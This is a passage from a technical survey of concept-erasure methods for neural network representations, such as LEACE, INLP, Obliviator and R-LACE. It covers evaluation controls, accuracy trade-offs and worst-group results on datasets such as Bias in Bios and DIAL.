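These three measures need no list of control concepts, since predicting text draws on everything the model has learned. But they are averages over many positions, so if an edit destroyed a fact that mattered at one position in a thousand, top-1 accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points. They also include the loss of the target concept itself, which an experimenter may want to exclude.

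Guerner, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*, separate the two with a measure called stability. Let X be the original representation, Z the part that remains after a projection, A the concept and W the next word. Then

stability = I_q(W; Z | A) / I(W; X | A).

Conditioning on the concept A excludes the information that A provides about the next word. The companion measure, containment, is 1 − I_q(W; R | A) / I(W; X | A), where R is the part the projection removed. A high value means R held little information about the next word beyond what the concept provides.

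The subscript q marks an artificial distribution in which Z and R come from independently chosen contexts. Using q keeps the leakage measure from penalizing a correct edit. For example, suppose the only verbs in a corpus are "goes", always singular, at 70%, and "walk", always plural, at 30%. One axis of the representation encodes number and another encodes the verb. Deleting the number axis is the right edit, but number can still be inferred from the verb, so the measured leakage is 0.88 bits. Only an edit that also deletes the verb would reduce the leakage to zero, so an engineer who picked the eraser with the least leakage would choose the more damaging one. Under q, the correct edit has zero leakage.

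Guerner and colleagues used LEACE to erase verb number from a large version of GPT-2, an early language model, and found a stability of 1.00 and a containment of 0.87. The erased direction held about 13% of the other information about the next word, but the rest of the vector apparently held it too, so none was lost. With the newer Llama 2, stability was 1.05, above its intended maximum of 1, so differences of a few hundredths are hard to interpret.

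### The random-erasure control

Deleting many directions from a network usually harms it, whatever they encode. The random-erasure control estimates that general harm. In *Amnesic Probing* it works as follows:

1. Erase the concept, count the k directions that the edit removed, and measure performance on the main task.
2. Return to the original representations, draw k random directions and project them out at the same layer.
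3. Measure the same task again and compare the two drops.

Before the comparison, the experimenter should confirm that the concept is gone. Jiang shows why with a representation that stores a label y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first coordinate, projecting out that direction disables the probe, but a new probe can read y from the second. Performance on the main task may collapse or survive, depending on which copy the network uses, and neither outcome shows whether the network needs y. Labels also remained readable after projection in trained networks. In one that tracked whether a string contained an odd number of ones, a probe scored 0.987 before the projection and 0.988 when refitted afterward. When Jiang instead removed all the directions that INLP found, two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their relative accuracy, while removing random subspaces of the same size reduced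 it by less than 3%.

If the random edit does as much harm as the concept edit, the experiment doesn't show whether the model uses the concept. Both edits may have ruined the model after hundreds of projections, as in the INLP test on dependency labels, where accuracy was below 10% after either edit. The two edits also need the same rank, because even random erasure can do damage if it removes enough directions. In Jiang's bracket-depth task, that damage began beyond 32 directions out of 128.

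A larger drop after the concept edit than after removing random directions shows that the removed directions matter more than typical ones, but this is a weak test because a typical direction contains little of the variance. In d dimensions, k random directions contain on average a share k/d of the total variance, so one random direction in BERT's 768 dimensions contains about 0.13%. If a concept direction contains 5%, removing it changes the vectors about as much as removing 38 random ones. A frozen network may then fail because its inputs differ from those it was trained on, and a researcher who compared the edit with removing one random direction would wrongly attribute the failure to the concept.

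Removing a learned concept direction often changes a representation much more than removing a random one. *Probing Spectrum-Like Organization of States of Mind in Transformer Representation Spaces* (2025) reports that the learned directions contained between 1.63% and 4.82% of the variance, while random directions contained 0.049% to 0.259% on average. In every test, the learned direction exceeded all 500 random ones. In *Geometric Evolution Maps* (2026), removing a concept direction reduced the separation between classes by 66.3% on average, and the median ratio of this effect to that of removing a random direction was about 2,552. Most of that ratio follows from geometry, because in d dimensions a random direction has an expected squared overlap of 1/d with any fixed direction. The paper notes that its baseline measures dimensionality.

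*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) acknowledges the same weakness in an experiment that removed a subspace at three layers during fine-tuning. Its random control matched the rank and the layers but not the share of the signal removed. The experimenters also used the same random subspace in all three training runs, so the differences between runs reflect only variation in training. *LEACE* avoids this second problem by drawing a new random subspace for each batch of text and averaging the results.

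A stronger control matches variance as well as rank. Jiang compared probe directions with random directions of similar variance (within 20%), and erasing the random ones caused a relative loss of at most 0.004 across 32 combinations of model and task. A match is not always possible, because when a concept direction contains more than half the variance, no direction at right angles to it can contain as much.

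Removing a single direction can also wrongly suggest that a model does not use the information. Many researchers rescale each coordinate to the same variance before they train a probe. Converting the probe's weights back to the original scale gives extra weight to coordinates that barely vary. In one of Jiang's pretrained models, the resulting direction had no more variance than a random one. Removing it lowered accuracy by only 0.02%, while removing the full INLP subspace destroyed almost all the model's accuracy. Jiang now disregards single-direction results unless the direction has at least three times the variance of a random one.

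Even with matched variance, the damage may come from losing a feature that merely correlates with the concept. For example, a word's position in the sentence correlates with its grammatical function.

### The gold-label test

The gold-label test, which *Amnesic Probing* calls the selectivity control, addresses that possibility by giving the erased label back. After erasing part of speech, for example, the experimenter appends 32 numbers to each edited vector. Every noun gets the same numbers, every verb gets a different set, and so on, so the numbers encode only the correct label. The longer vectors no longer fit the old output layer, so the experimenter extends it with randomly initialized weights and trains it together with the label vectors, keeping the rest of the network frozen. If accuracy returns to its original level, the label was enough to make up for the damage; otherwise, the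 edit removed something else that the model needed.

With dependency labels, accuracy was 94.12% before the edit and recovered only to 73.78% when the labels were returned. Elazar and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to the large number of directions INLP had removed. A full recovery is harder to interpret, because the trained layer may have learned to use the label in place of other lost information, or to adjust to the changed vectors. The label can also supply information the model never had. When BERT predicted masked words, its accuracy rose from 56.98% before erasure to 66.49% after coarse part of speech was erased and then returned as a label, because the true part of speech of a hidden word is a strong clue.

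The original accuracy is too low a target. When Elazar and colleagues also gave the labels and the additional training to the unedited model, its accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, so an edited model that only matched the original 94% could still be missing that much. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues came close to the unedited model's improved accuracy, reaching about 97% with mean projection and LEACE. Even matching it would show only that the label compensates for the damage on this task, since the edit may have removed information that the task doesn't need.

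### Trade-off curves, budgets and coverage

Comparing two erasure methods by task accuracy alone favors the one that erases less. A fairer comparison also includes leakage, which Avitan and colleagues define as the accuracy of a newly trained nonlinear probe minus the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. They use its absolute value to choose between edits because the probe should match that baseline rather than fall below it.

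An iterative eraser produces a sequence of edits, and plotting task accuracy against leakage for each one gives a trade-off curve. A one-step method such as LEACE gives a single point. One method is better than another if it has higher accuracy at every level of leakage. If method A has 78% accuracy with 10 points of leakage and method B has 74% with 2, those results alone don't show which is better. If A's accuracy falls to 71% at 2 points of leakage, B is better when leakage must be that low. When the curves cross, the choice depends on how much leakage the application can tolerate.

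A damage budget reduces the curve to one number. Avitan and colleagues count only losses as damage,

D_Y = max(0, Y_clean − Y_edit),

and set limits of 1, 3, 5 and 10 percentage points. For each method, they report the edit with the least leakage among those within the limit. Choosing the best of many edits on the same test examples that provide the reported score, as they appear to do, gives iterative methods a small advantage. Small budgets also strain the data. Each image test uses 300 photographs, so one point on a single control attribute is three photographs.

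When the erased concept is correlated with the task label, a budget for lost accuracy can be impossible to meet. For example, "male" and "wearing lipstick" have a correlation of 0.80. If we assume for simplicity that both labels are balanced, the inequality of Zhao and Gordon implies that no classifier can predict lipstick with more than 60% accuracy from a representation fully independent of gender. A probe that started at 90% would lose at least 30 points, which exceeds even the 10-point budget for that attribute.

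Sometimes a method has no edit within the budget. Coverage is the share of settings, meaning combinations of model, dataset and concept, in which it has at least one. An average over the covered settings alone flatters a method that fails on the hard ones. Suppose there are five easy settings and five hard ones, each hard one with 30 points of leakage before erasure:

| Method | Leakage in easy settings | Leakage in hard settings | Coverage | Average over covered settings |
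|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 6 | 10 of 10 | 3 |
| B | 1 | no edit within budget | 5 of 10 | 1 |

B has the better average although A is better in every setting. One correction is to compare the two only in settings where both have a result, which gives 0 for A and 1 for B. Another is to count each of B's failures as the original 30 points, because leaving the vectors unedited is always within budget. This raises B's average to 15.5.

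The same effect appears in the experiments of Avitan and colleagues. For one variant of their eraser, average leakage rose from 5.7 to 9.8 points when the budget increased from 1 to 3 points. The average rose because coverage grew from 20 to 30 of the 39 text settings, and the ten added settings were harder. Within a single setting, a looser budget can only bring the best edit closer to chance or leave it unchanged. If leakage in the original 20 settings did not change, the ten added settings averaged 18 points.

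Coverage does not protect against damage that the control concepts don't measure. Avitan and colleagues acknowledge that surgicality applies only to the concepts they labeled. Profession is the only control when they erase gender from the biographies, so an edit that preserved profession but damaged information about education or nationality would stay within every budget.

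## Main-task accuracy after erasure

*LEACE* reports that erasing gender from representations of the Bias in Bios biographies with a linear method lowered profession accuracy by only 2 points, or by about 1 after refitting. The classifier also became less biased. The correlation between its gender gap in each profession and women's share of that profession fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

These figures show how much accuracy is lost by making the average vectors of women and men equal, which is all that linear guardedness requires. Full independence can reduce accuracy far more. In the earlier example of two labels that agree 80% of the time, linear erasure of a noiseless representation lost no accuracy, while full independence limited any classifier to 70%. LEACE moves the biographies' vectors along a single direction in a 768-dimensional space. The two groups can still differ in how widely their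 vectors spread, or in which combinations of features occur together, and a nonlinear classifier can use those differences to tell the groups apart.

Nonlinear probes predict gender from the original BERT vectors with 99.4% accuracy, while always guessing "man" gives 53.7%. Akbari and colleagues tested several older erasure methods, some of them nonlinear, and the best still left gender accuracy about 8 points above that baseline. They designed their own method, Obliviator, to close this gap.

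### How Obliviator works

Obliviator needs a measure of dependence that also detects nonlinear links. It uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which compares examples in pairs. HSIC is large when examples with similar vectors also tend to have the same label. For n examples, the estimate is

HSIC = (1/n²) tr(K H L H),

where K lists the similarity of every pair of vectors, L lists the similarity of every pair of labels, and H subtracts the averages. The similarity of two vectors falls smoothly with the distance between them. With a suitable similarity function and unlimited data, HSIC is zero only if the vectors and labels are independent.

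In the earlier noiseless example, linear erasure made the two class averages equal, so the covariance was zero even though each of the four remaining values still belonged to a single class. HSIC detects this remaining dependence if the similarity function is narrow enough to tell the four values apart.

Each round of Obliviator has two steps. In the first, a small neural network turns the current vectors X′ into new vectors Z. Training minimizes

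HSIC(Z, A) − τ₁ HSIC(Z, Y) − τ₂ HSIC(Z, X) − τ₃ HSIC(Z, X′),

where A is the concept, Y the main-task label and X the original representation. The first term penalizes information about gender. The others reward Z for keeping profession, the original vector and the current vector "visible", meaning that a smooth function of Z can pick them up. On the biographies the weights are τ₁ = 4, τ₂ = 0.02 and τ₃ = 0.05. An engineer without profession labels drops the second term and raises the last two weights to 0.05 and 0.1.

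Akbari and colleagues keep the terms for X and X′ even when they have task labels. HSIC sums many separate patterns of dependence, and training tends to lose the weak ones. A pattern that is weak when measured against the profession labels may be stronger when measured against the original vectors, so the extra terms make training more likely to preserve it.

The second step searches for functions of Z that covary strongly with X, X′ and, if available, Y, but have no covariance with the concept. The values of these functions become the input to the next round, which makes the remaining task information easier for the next network to preserve. When Akbari and colleagues trained a single network instead of using rounds, with either one or four hidden layers, accuracy on both gender and profession fell at first and then oscillated, and erasure was never complete.

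### What the curves show

Each round produces an edit, so one run gives a curve of profession accuracy against gender accuracy. Akbari and colleagues measured leakage at each point by training three neural networks and seven support vector machines (classifiers that can draw curved boundaries by comparing examples) and taking the highest accuracy of the ten.

After the single-step edit with four hidden layers, the neural probes predicted gender at chance, while a support vector machine was still right about 80% of the time. When Akbari and colleagues then compressed the same vectors with Obliviator's second step, the neural probes matched the support vector machine. The first edit had left the gender information in a form that the neural probes failed to learn, so it was important to use several kinds of probe.

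The last few points of gender accuracy take the longest to remove. On BERT representations of biographies without profession labels, Obliviator took 22 seconds to lower gender accuracy from 99.4% to 70%. Lowering it from 60% to chance took 324 seconds, two-thirds of the run.

How much task accuracy survives erasure depends on whether the method has information about the task. On DIAL-Mention, Obliviator removed race with little loss of accuracy when it had the task labels and a clear loss when it did not. Fine-tuning BERT on the task before erasure also prevented most of the loss, even when the erasure did not use the labels. On the biographies, the labels made less difference early in the erasure and more near full erasure. Akbari and colleagues suggest that the 28 professions account for much of the variation among biographies, so a term that preserves the vectors in general also preserves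 profession. A two-valued label like "mentions a user" is a smaller part of a tweet's vector and is easier to lose.

A representation can lose other information even when accuracy on the main task stays high. In one run on fine-tuned BERT, Obliviator had reduced the representation of each biography to three numbers by the stage where gender accuracy was about 60% and profession accuracy about 85%. Three numbers can separate the common professions well, but they are unlikely to preserve much else about a person's education, employer or nationality, and none of the accuracy curves would show that loss.

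The older methods stopped short of full erasure in every setting. The table gives the remaining gap for the best of them, in percentage points above the accuracy of always guessing the most common class:

| Dataset | Original BERT vectors | Vectors from fine-tuned BERT |
|---|---|---|
| DIAL-Mention (race) | 12 | 12 |
| DIAL-Sentiment (race) | 9 | 13 |
| Bias in Bios (gender) | 8 | 14 |

The other methods' task accuracy is not directly comparable with Obliviator's at full erasure, because some of the information they preserved is about the concept. At equal levels of leakage, Obliviator had higher task accuracy than all of them on every dataset.

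Obliviator's erasure may also be less complete than its curves suggest. Akbari and colleagues report the gap between the shares of women and men assigned to each profession, averaged over professions. If Z were fully independent of gender, this gap would be zero apart from sampling noise. It fell only from 0.0204 to 0.0147 on BERT and from 0.0205 to 0.0120 on DeepSeek. If the average gives all 28 professions equal weight, the BERT gaps after erasure add up to 0.41. Someone who saw only the predicted profession could then guess gender with at least 57% accuracy, above the 53.7% baseline.

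### Results across language models

Akbari and colleagues also repeated the biography experiment with GPT-2 (which represents a text with 768 numbers, as BERT does), a Llama model (2,048 numbers) and a DeepSeek model (4,096). They expected more capable models to separate gender from profession better, and so to lose less when gender is erased.

Obliviator's curves on GPT-2 closely matched its curves on BERT. FaRM and KRaM, which are based on how compactly vectors can be encoded, reduced profession accuracy almost to chance, and INLP also did worse than on BERT. Obliviator erased more gender information from the same vectors while preserving much more about profession, so the drop to near chance was caused by the methods and was not an unavoidable result of GPT-2's representations. Successful erasure is also meaningless when task accuracy is near chance, since replacing every vector with zeros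 would do as well.

Obliviator preserved more profession accuracy on Llama and DeepSeek than on BERT. It did best with DeepSeek and profession labels, where Akbari and colleagues describe the loss at full erasure as mild. They plot these results as curves without giving the underlying numbers.

Simai and colleagues reran Obliviator on the same four models and give approximate numbers. Their eraser, the reconstruction network described earlier, uses HSIC as its penalty and needs no profession labels. Ranges for Obliviator cover the versions without and with those labels.

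| Model | Profession accuracy before erasure | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues | Profession accuracy, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 80.5% | about 56% | about 74% | 56% without labels, 61% with |
| GPT-2 | not reported | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
| Llama | 83.4% | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |
| DeepSeek | 84.8% | about 57% | 76.3% | 50–70% |

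A fall from 84.8% to 70% or less on DeepSeek is hard to call mild. The two papers used different probes, and Simai and colleagues had an interest in showing that their method was better. However, they applied the same selection rule to every method, training each with five random seeds and reporting the seed with the best trade-off. Erasure was also much weaker in the Llama row than in the others, at 9 points above the baseline, so the small 2-point loss there is not evidence that gender was easier to remove from that model.

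Simai and colleagues attribute their method's advantage to how each method preserves information. HSIC between Z and X depends on the scale and shape of the vectors as well as their content. Shrinking every vector in Z toward zero by the same factor loses no information, because it can be reversed, but it also shrinks HSIC toward zero. Obliviator rescales its vectors to prevent this, but HSIC can still be higher for vectors that suit the similarity function than for vectors that retain more information. Reconstructing X from Z and the gender label is a more direct test of what Z retains.

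Their method also loses more main-task accuracy as erasure nears completion. On BERT, gender accuracy was 60.4% and profession accuracy was 76.3% after 200 passes through the data. After 500 passes, they were 54.7% and 72.3%, so removing the last 6 points of gender accuracy lowered profession accuracy by 4 points. Some dependence probably remained even where probes found almost none. On the two tweet datasets, a statistical test detected no dependence between Z and race in any of 20 samples of 1,000 tweets. With 5,000 tweets per sample, it detected dependence in 13 of 20 samples from DIAL-Mention and 10 of 20 from DIAL-Sentiment, when chance alone would produce about one in 20.

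### The effect of a skewed sample

The biographies have a fixed correlation between gender and profession. To vary the correlation, Akbari and colleagues used the sentiment tweets at four settings from 50% to 80%. They took vectors from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emoji, and ran Obliviator without sentiment labels. The table gives sentiment accuracy at four stages of the erasure. The last row is the ceiling from Zhao and Gordon's inequality, on the assumption that the test tweets have the same skew and both labels are balanced:

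| Race accuracy | 50% split | 60% split | 70% split | 80% split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| before erasure | 75.4% | 75.6% | 74.2% | 72.4% |
| 75% | 75.3% | 74.7% | 73.9% | 70.4% |
| 65% | 74.8% | 72.9% | 68.8% | 64.1% |
| 55% | 74.5% | 69.6% | 62.8% | 57.8% |
| ceiling under full independence | 100% | 90% | 80% | 70% |

When the race and sentiment labels are unrelated, erasing race lowers sentiment accuracy by less than 1 point. The loss is 6 points at the 60% split, 11 at 70% and nearly 15 at 80%. Most of it occurs late in the erasure, so an engineer who can tolerate some leakage of race can avoid most of the loss. At the 70% split, sentiment accuracy falls by only 0.3 points by the time race accuracy reaches 75%, then by another 11 points as race accuracy falls to 55%.

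Akbari and colleagues attribute the pattern to biased estimation, since a skewed sample misrepresents how strongly race and sentiment depend on each other in tweets generally. That is a good reason not to fit an eraser on such a sample and use it elsewhere, but it doesn't explain the whole loss within the sample, where the dependence is real and the ceiling would apply even if it were estimated perfectly. At the 80% split, the ceiling forces a loss of at least 2.4 points. At the 60% and 70% splits, it is above the accuracy before erasure, so the inequality alone doesn't force any loss. However, the inequality allows for a classifier that would otherwise be perfect, and tweets are often ambiguous, so the true minimum loss is probably larger than the inequality implies. It is probably also smaller than the loss Obliviator incurred, but the experiment doesn't show where it lies between the two.

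### A sweep with a known answer

Synthetic data can remove this uncertainty, because the experimenter knows exactly what the concept overlaps with. In the simulation by Simai and colleagues described earlier, the four-valued concept depends on one of three random numbers, u, through

s = αu + √(1 − α²) ε,

where ε is random noise. The concept's four values are the quarters of the distribution of s, from lowest to highest. When α is 0, the concept has nothing to do with u. When α is 1, it states which quarter u falls in.

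This design has a minimum loss that can be calculated. If Z is fully independent of the concept, any prediction of u from Z must have the same average in all four classes. The prediction therefore cannot explain the variance between the classes' averages of u, which is 0.86α² of the total variance. Simai and colleagues did not report this limit, but their results can be compared with it. They plotted how well a probe could recover u but did not list the values. They did list the error of a related test, in which the network uses Z to construct the vector that the same three numbers would have produced with a different concept value. Leaving the vector unchanged gives an error of about 1.53.

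| α | Minimum share of u's variance lost | Error in constructing the changed vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.011 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.020 |
| 0.5 | 22% | 0.056 |
| 0.75 | 48% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 86% | 0.206 |

The minimum loss grows with the square of α, so it is very small when the dependence is weak and nearly total when the dependence is strong. This agrees with the reported curves, in which a probe could still recover most of u at α = 0.5 and progressively less at higher values.

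### Worst-group accuracy under linear erasure

All the results so far are averages over examples. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured worst-group accuracy on four datasets and found much larger losses, even though they required only that linear probes fail. Waterbirds contains pictures of land birds and water birds, and the concept to erase is the background, which usually matches the type of bird. Jigsaw consists of online comments. The other two are DIAL-Mention and a subset of the biographies. Pont and Garth first reduced every representation to 128 dimensions.

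They also tried to reduce the overlap between concept and task before erasing anything. They measure overlap by erasing the concept with LEACE and checking how much harder the task becomes for a linear probe. If m is the probe's improvement over a constant guess before the erasure and m′ is its improvement afterward, the interference is

r = 1 − m′/m.

A value of 0 means that the erasure did no harm to the task, and 1 means that it removed everything a linear probe could use. Pont and Garth train a transformation of the vectors that lowers the interference while keeping the task predictable, and then apply an ordinary eraser. They call this disentangling. (With more than two concepts, they use a tool from topology to select which of the many pairwise overlaps to reduce.)

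| Dataset | Unedited | INLP | LEACE | Obliviator | Disentangling, then LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 56.5% | 27.9% | 13.7% | 18.7% | 74.5% |
| Biographies (subset) | 78.8% | 59.5% | 59.5% | 58.2% | 81.6% |
| DIAL-Mention | 39.2% | 52.1% | 50.5% | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Jigsaw | 53.3% | 55.6% | 52.6% | 52.6% | 60.6% |

LEACE lowered worst-group accuracy by 43 points on Waterbirds and by 19 points on a subset of the biographies. On the full set of biographies, average accuracy fell by about 1 point after refitting. The two experiments also differ in the use of 128-dimensional vectors, but the contrast is consistent with the earlier calculation, in which subtracting a correlated concept narrowed the margins of the typical examples.

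An accuracy of 13.7% on a two-way choice means the classifier was wrong about most of the group. One likely reason is that once the margins are narrow, a classifier tends to predict the more common label and so misclassifies a group with the rarer one. A test on DIAL-Mention supports this explanation. When Pont and Garth increased the share of the more common task label from 50% to 75%, their method's lead over the best standard eraser grew from 3.5 points to 26.3.

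One experiment on Jigsaw varied how often the concept and task labels agreed. When they agreed in 50% of the comments, the proposed method was no better than the best standard eraser. At every higher correlation it had better main-task accuracy, with the largest gain, 7.3 points, at 80% agreement. So some of the accuracy loss from standard erasers is avoidable when the labels are correlated and the goal is only linear guardedness.

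The size of the improvement is harder to interpret. The transformation learns from the task labels, which INLP and LEACE do not use, and it raised worst-group accuracy above that of the unedited vectors on all four datasets. An eraser that only avoided damage would not be expected to do that, so part of the gain must come from training the representation for the task, which might have helped even without erasure. The improvement also does not contradict the limits on full independence, because the main comparison measures leakage only with linear probes.

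### When erasure improves the task

Two rows in that table show gains instead of losses. On DIAL-Mention, INLP raised worst-group accuracy from 39.2% to 52.1% and LEACE raised it to 50.5%, both without using the task labels. INLP also produced a small gain on Jigsaw. The unedited DIAL-Mention classifier probably used dialect as a clue to whether a tweet mentioned someone, which caused errors on tweets that didn't fit the usual pattern. Erasure removed that clue, and accuracy rose on the group where it had been lowest.

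Erasure can also help when no classifier is trained and the vectors are compared by distance. Suppose a researcher wants to group a mix of newspaper articles and social media posts by topic. Each vector has a topic coordinate of ±1 and a source coordinate of ±3. Two documents on the same topic from different sources are 6 units apart, while those on different topics from the same source are only 2 apart. A search for similar documents will therefore rank a shared source above a shared topic, and dividing the collection into two clusters will separate articles from posts. Removing the source coordinate reduces the first distance to 0 and leaves the second at 2, so both the search results and the clusters then depend on topic.

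A trained linear classifier would gain little from this edit, because it could give the source coordinate a weight of zero. Distance has no adjustable weights, so every coordinate affects it, including those irrelevant to the task.

The benefit depends on removing the right direction. A researcher without source labels might remove the top principal components, the directions in which the vectors vary most. This works here because the vectors vary more by source than by topic. In a collection from a single newspaper, the largest differences might be between topics, and the same procedure would then remove the topic information the researcher wanted.

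### Whether the model or the data sets the price

Akbari and colleagues conclude from their DeepSeek result that the trade-off between erasure and accuracy is "a diagnostic of the specific model's learned dependencies" and does not necessarily reflect a link in the world. That claim can be tested using the limits derived earlier, because Zhao and Gordon's inequality involves only the labels and is the same for every model.

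For the biographies, a rough estimate supports the second half of the claim. With more than two task labels, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least half the sum of the differences between women's and men's rates across all professions. In the predictions of Akbari and colleagues' unedited BERT classifier, these differences average 0.0204. If that average weights the 28 professions equally and the true rates differ by about as much, the two error rates must add up to at least 0.29. A classifier that made all of these errors on women, who are 46.3% of the sample, would have an overall error rate of 13%. The maximum accuracy would then be about 87%, which is higher than any accuracy Simai and colleagues report for an unedited model. The correlation between gender and profession in this dataset therefore doesn't, by itself, make any of the observed loss unavoidable.

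The loss depends partly on the erasure method, so it doesn't necessarily show what the model has learned. An engineer could take the unedited BERT classifier's predictions and change some of those for women until each profession made up the same share of predictions for women as for men. The changed predictions would be a representation fully independent of gender. The engineer would have to change about 29% of the women's predictions, or 13% of all predictions, and each change could make at most one correct prediction wrong, so accuracy would fall from 80.5% to no lower than 67%. In the tests by Simai and colleagues, Obliviator reached 56% without profession labels and 61% with them, while gender was still slightly predictable. At least 11 points of its loss on BERT without labels, and 6 with them, therefore came from the method. This estimate is approximate because it combines numbers from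 two papers with different classifiers. The 74% that Simai and colleagues obtained from the same BERT vectors, at about the same gender accuracy, also suggests that the method caused part of the loss.

Their results also weaken the comparison between models. With their eraser, profession accuracy fell by about 6.5 points on BERT and 8.5 on DeepSeek at similar levels of leakage. If gender and profession were more separate in DeepSeek's representations, its accuracy should have fallen less. Akbari and colleagues did not measure this separation independently, so their evidence for it is the same trade-off curves it is meant to explain. Obliviator may have worked better on DeepSeek because its vectors suited that method.

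A model can still affect how much main-task accuracy erasure removes, because it may mix two labels that another model would store separately. But even a model that separates them perfectly cannot raise the maximum accuracy possible after erasure.

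## How damage grows with the number of dimensions removed

Erasure methods cause some unnecessary loss by removing more directions than the concept requires. Linear guardedness requires removing only a small, easily calculated number of directions, but INLP often removes many times more. The damage depends on which directions are removed as well as how many. Removing a dozen chosen directions from BERT's representations does more harm than removing hundreds of random ones, which can have little effect.

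### The minimum for linear guardedness

Suppose the concept has k classes. Let Zⱼ be 1 for examples in class j and 0 for all others. Let pⱼ be the share of examples in class j, μⱼ their average vector and μ the average over all examples. The proof in *LEACE* uses the covariance between the representation X and each of these labels:

Cov(X, Zⱼ) = pⱼ(μⱼ − μ).

The covariance between the representation x and each class label is a vector, so k classes give k vectors. An affine edit x → Mx + b achieves linear guardedness exactly when M maps all k vectors to zero. Every example belongs to exactly one class, so its k labels add up to 1. A constant has zero covariance with anything, so the k vectors add up to zero, and at most k − 1 of them are linearly independent. Removing the directions they span is enough for linear guardedness, and no affine edit that removes fewer directions can achieve it.

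The number of dimensions removed can be below k − 1. If the average vectors for reviews with low, medium and high ratings lie on one line, removing one direction makes all three averages equal.

Some implementations of mean projection use one direction per class, but this doesn't increase the number of independent directions removed. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues take the difference between each class's average and the average of the rest. That difference is a rescaled copy of μⱼ − μ, the class average minus the overall average, so their 41 projections for 41 dependency labels remove at most 40 independent directions.

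### Why INLP removes more

INLP projects out the weights of one probe after another. Multiplying many projections together accumulates rounding errors, so Ravfogel and colleagues keep a list of all the weight vectors and, after each round, project their span out of the original representations. A probe for more than two classes has one weight vector per class, so 20 rounds on the 41 dependency labels can project out 820 weight vectors.

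One round would be enough if the probe's weights pointed along the differences between the class averages. They usually don't, because a good probe gives less weight to coordinates that vary widely within each class. If two classes form bell-shaped clouds with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best linear probe has weights proportional to

w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂).

For example, suppose the class averages differ by 1 in each of two coordinates, and the variances within each class are 1 and 4. The weights are then proportional to (1, 0.25). Projecting out this direction leaves only the direction (−0.25, 1), along which the averages still differ by about 0.73. A second round removes that direction too, leaving nothing. Mean projection would remove (1, 1) and keep (1, −1).

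The same problem occurs in higher dimensions. Each round adds a direction built by applying one more power of Σ⁻¹ to the difference between the averages. With ideal probes, making the averages equal takes one round for each distinct variance among the principal directions in which they differ. For BERT, this could mean removing all 768 directions. Real probes stop detecting the concept earlier, once the remaining difference is too small to use.

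INLP is not optimal for classification. It relies on the idea that removing the direction that best predicts a concept also hides the concept best. This is true for some objectives. For instance, removing the direction with the most variance lowers the total variance most. It is not true for the logistic loss, which many classifiers minimize. INLP has to remove many directions even on the examples used to fit it, so overfitting doesn't explain why it needs so many.

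*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) introduced R-LACE, which searches directly for a projection of a fixed rank. It alternates between fitting a linear classifier to the projected vectors and adjusting the projection to raise that classifier's loss. In tests on six image attributes, including glasses, smiles and hats, removing one direction from the raw pixels lowered accuracy on each attribute to less than 1% above that of always guessing the most common label. The projection often just set pixels to zero, which shows the limits of this kind of edit. In a comparison on the BERT biographies in *LEACE*, R-LACE, unlike INLP, came close to erasing gender linearly with a small edit.

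The excess is larger for concepts with more classes. In an experiment in *LEACE*, erasing 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT's representations with LEACE lowered the rank of the vectors by 17. After 20 rounds, INLP had lowered it by 360, which is 21 times as much and almost half of the 768 dimensions. INLP still erased the tags less completely, since a probe could predict them better than always guessing the most common tag.

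### Task features in the concept probe

The extra directions can also contain the information that the main task needs. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a concept probe can use task features even when the concept's own features would give perfect accuracy.

The proof assumes an ideal representation that stores the concept feature z_p and the task feature z_m in separate coordinates. Training maximizes the probe's margin, the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest examples. If the task feature also separates the concept's classes among those nearest examples, tilting the boundary slightly toward the task feature moves it away from all of them. The other examples are far enough from the boundary that a slight tilt does not reduce the margin. The probe with the widest margin therefore gives the task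 feature some weight.

Four examples are enough to show the effect:

| Concept | Concept feature z_p | Task feature z_m |
|---|---|---|
| + | 1 | 1 |
| + | 3 | −1 |
| − | −1 | −1 |
| − | −3 | 1 |

The task label is the sign of z_m. It matches the concept label in two of the four examples, so the two labels are unrelated overall. A probe that uses only z_p classifies every example correctly with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both features equally is also always correct and has the largest possible margin, 1.41.

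Projecting out this second probe's direction replaces z_m with (z_m − z_p)/2. The new value is zero in the two examples where concept and task agree, so the edit has erased the information about their task labels. In the other two, the new value depends partly on the concept, and so does the output of a frozen task classifier that was previously unaffected by it. The class averages still differ, so INLP runs another round and removes the only remaining direction. Mean projection would delete z_p and leave z_m untouched, because the class averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so all the damage in this example comes from INLP.

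Kumar and colleagues call the first effect "mixing" and prove that later rounds cannot undo it. They also show that each additional independent projection shortens the vectors, so enough rounds reduce them to zero.

When the concept and task labels are correlated, INLP can remove task features even if every probe is ideal. In the earlier example with x = (a, s), s equals the task label y plus noise, and y agrees with the concept a in 80% of cases. The first round removes a. With a noise level of 0.5, s alone still predicts a with 79% accuracy, so the second round removes s and leaves nothing that predicts y. LEACE removes only one direction, and y can still be predicted with 83.0% accuracy. INLP lowers accuracy on y by 48 points, of which about 15 are necessary for linear guardedness and the other 33 come from the second round.

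To test the argument on trained networks, Kumar and colleagues applied INLP to classifiers that didn't use the concept in the first place. They trained each one on examples with a single value of the concept, so that it was useless as a clue, and then kept the classifier frozen. An eraser that removed only the concept would leave its accuracy unchanged. Three datasets used RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT:

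| Main task | Concept to erase |
|---|---|
| whether one sentence contradicts another | presence of negation words |
| whether a tweet mentions another user | author's gender |
| whether a tweet is positive or negative | author's race |

In a fourth, artificial dataset, the task was to detect number words and the concept was sentence length.

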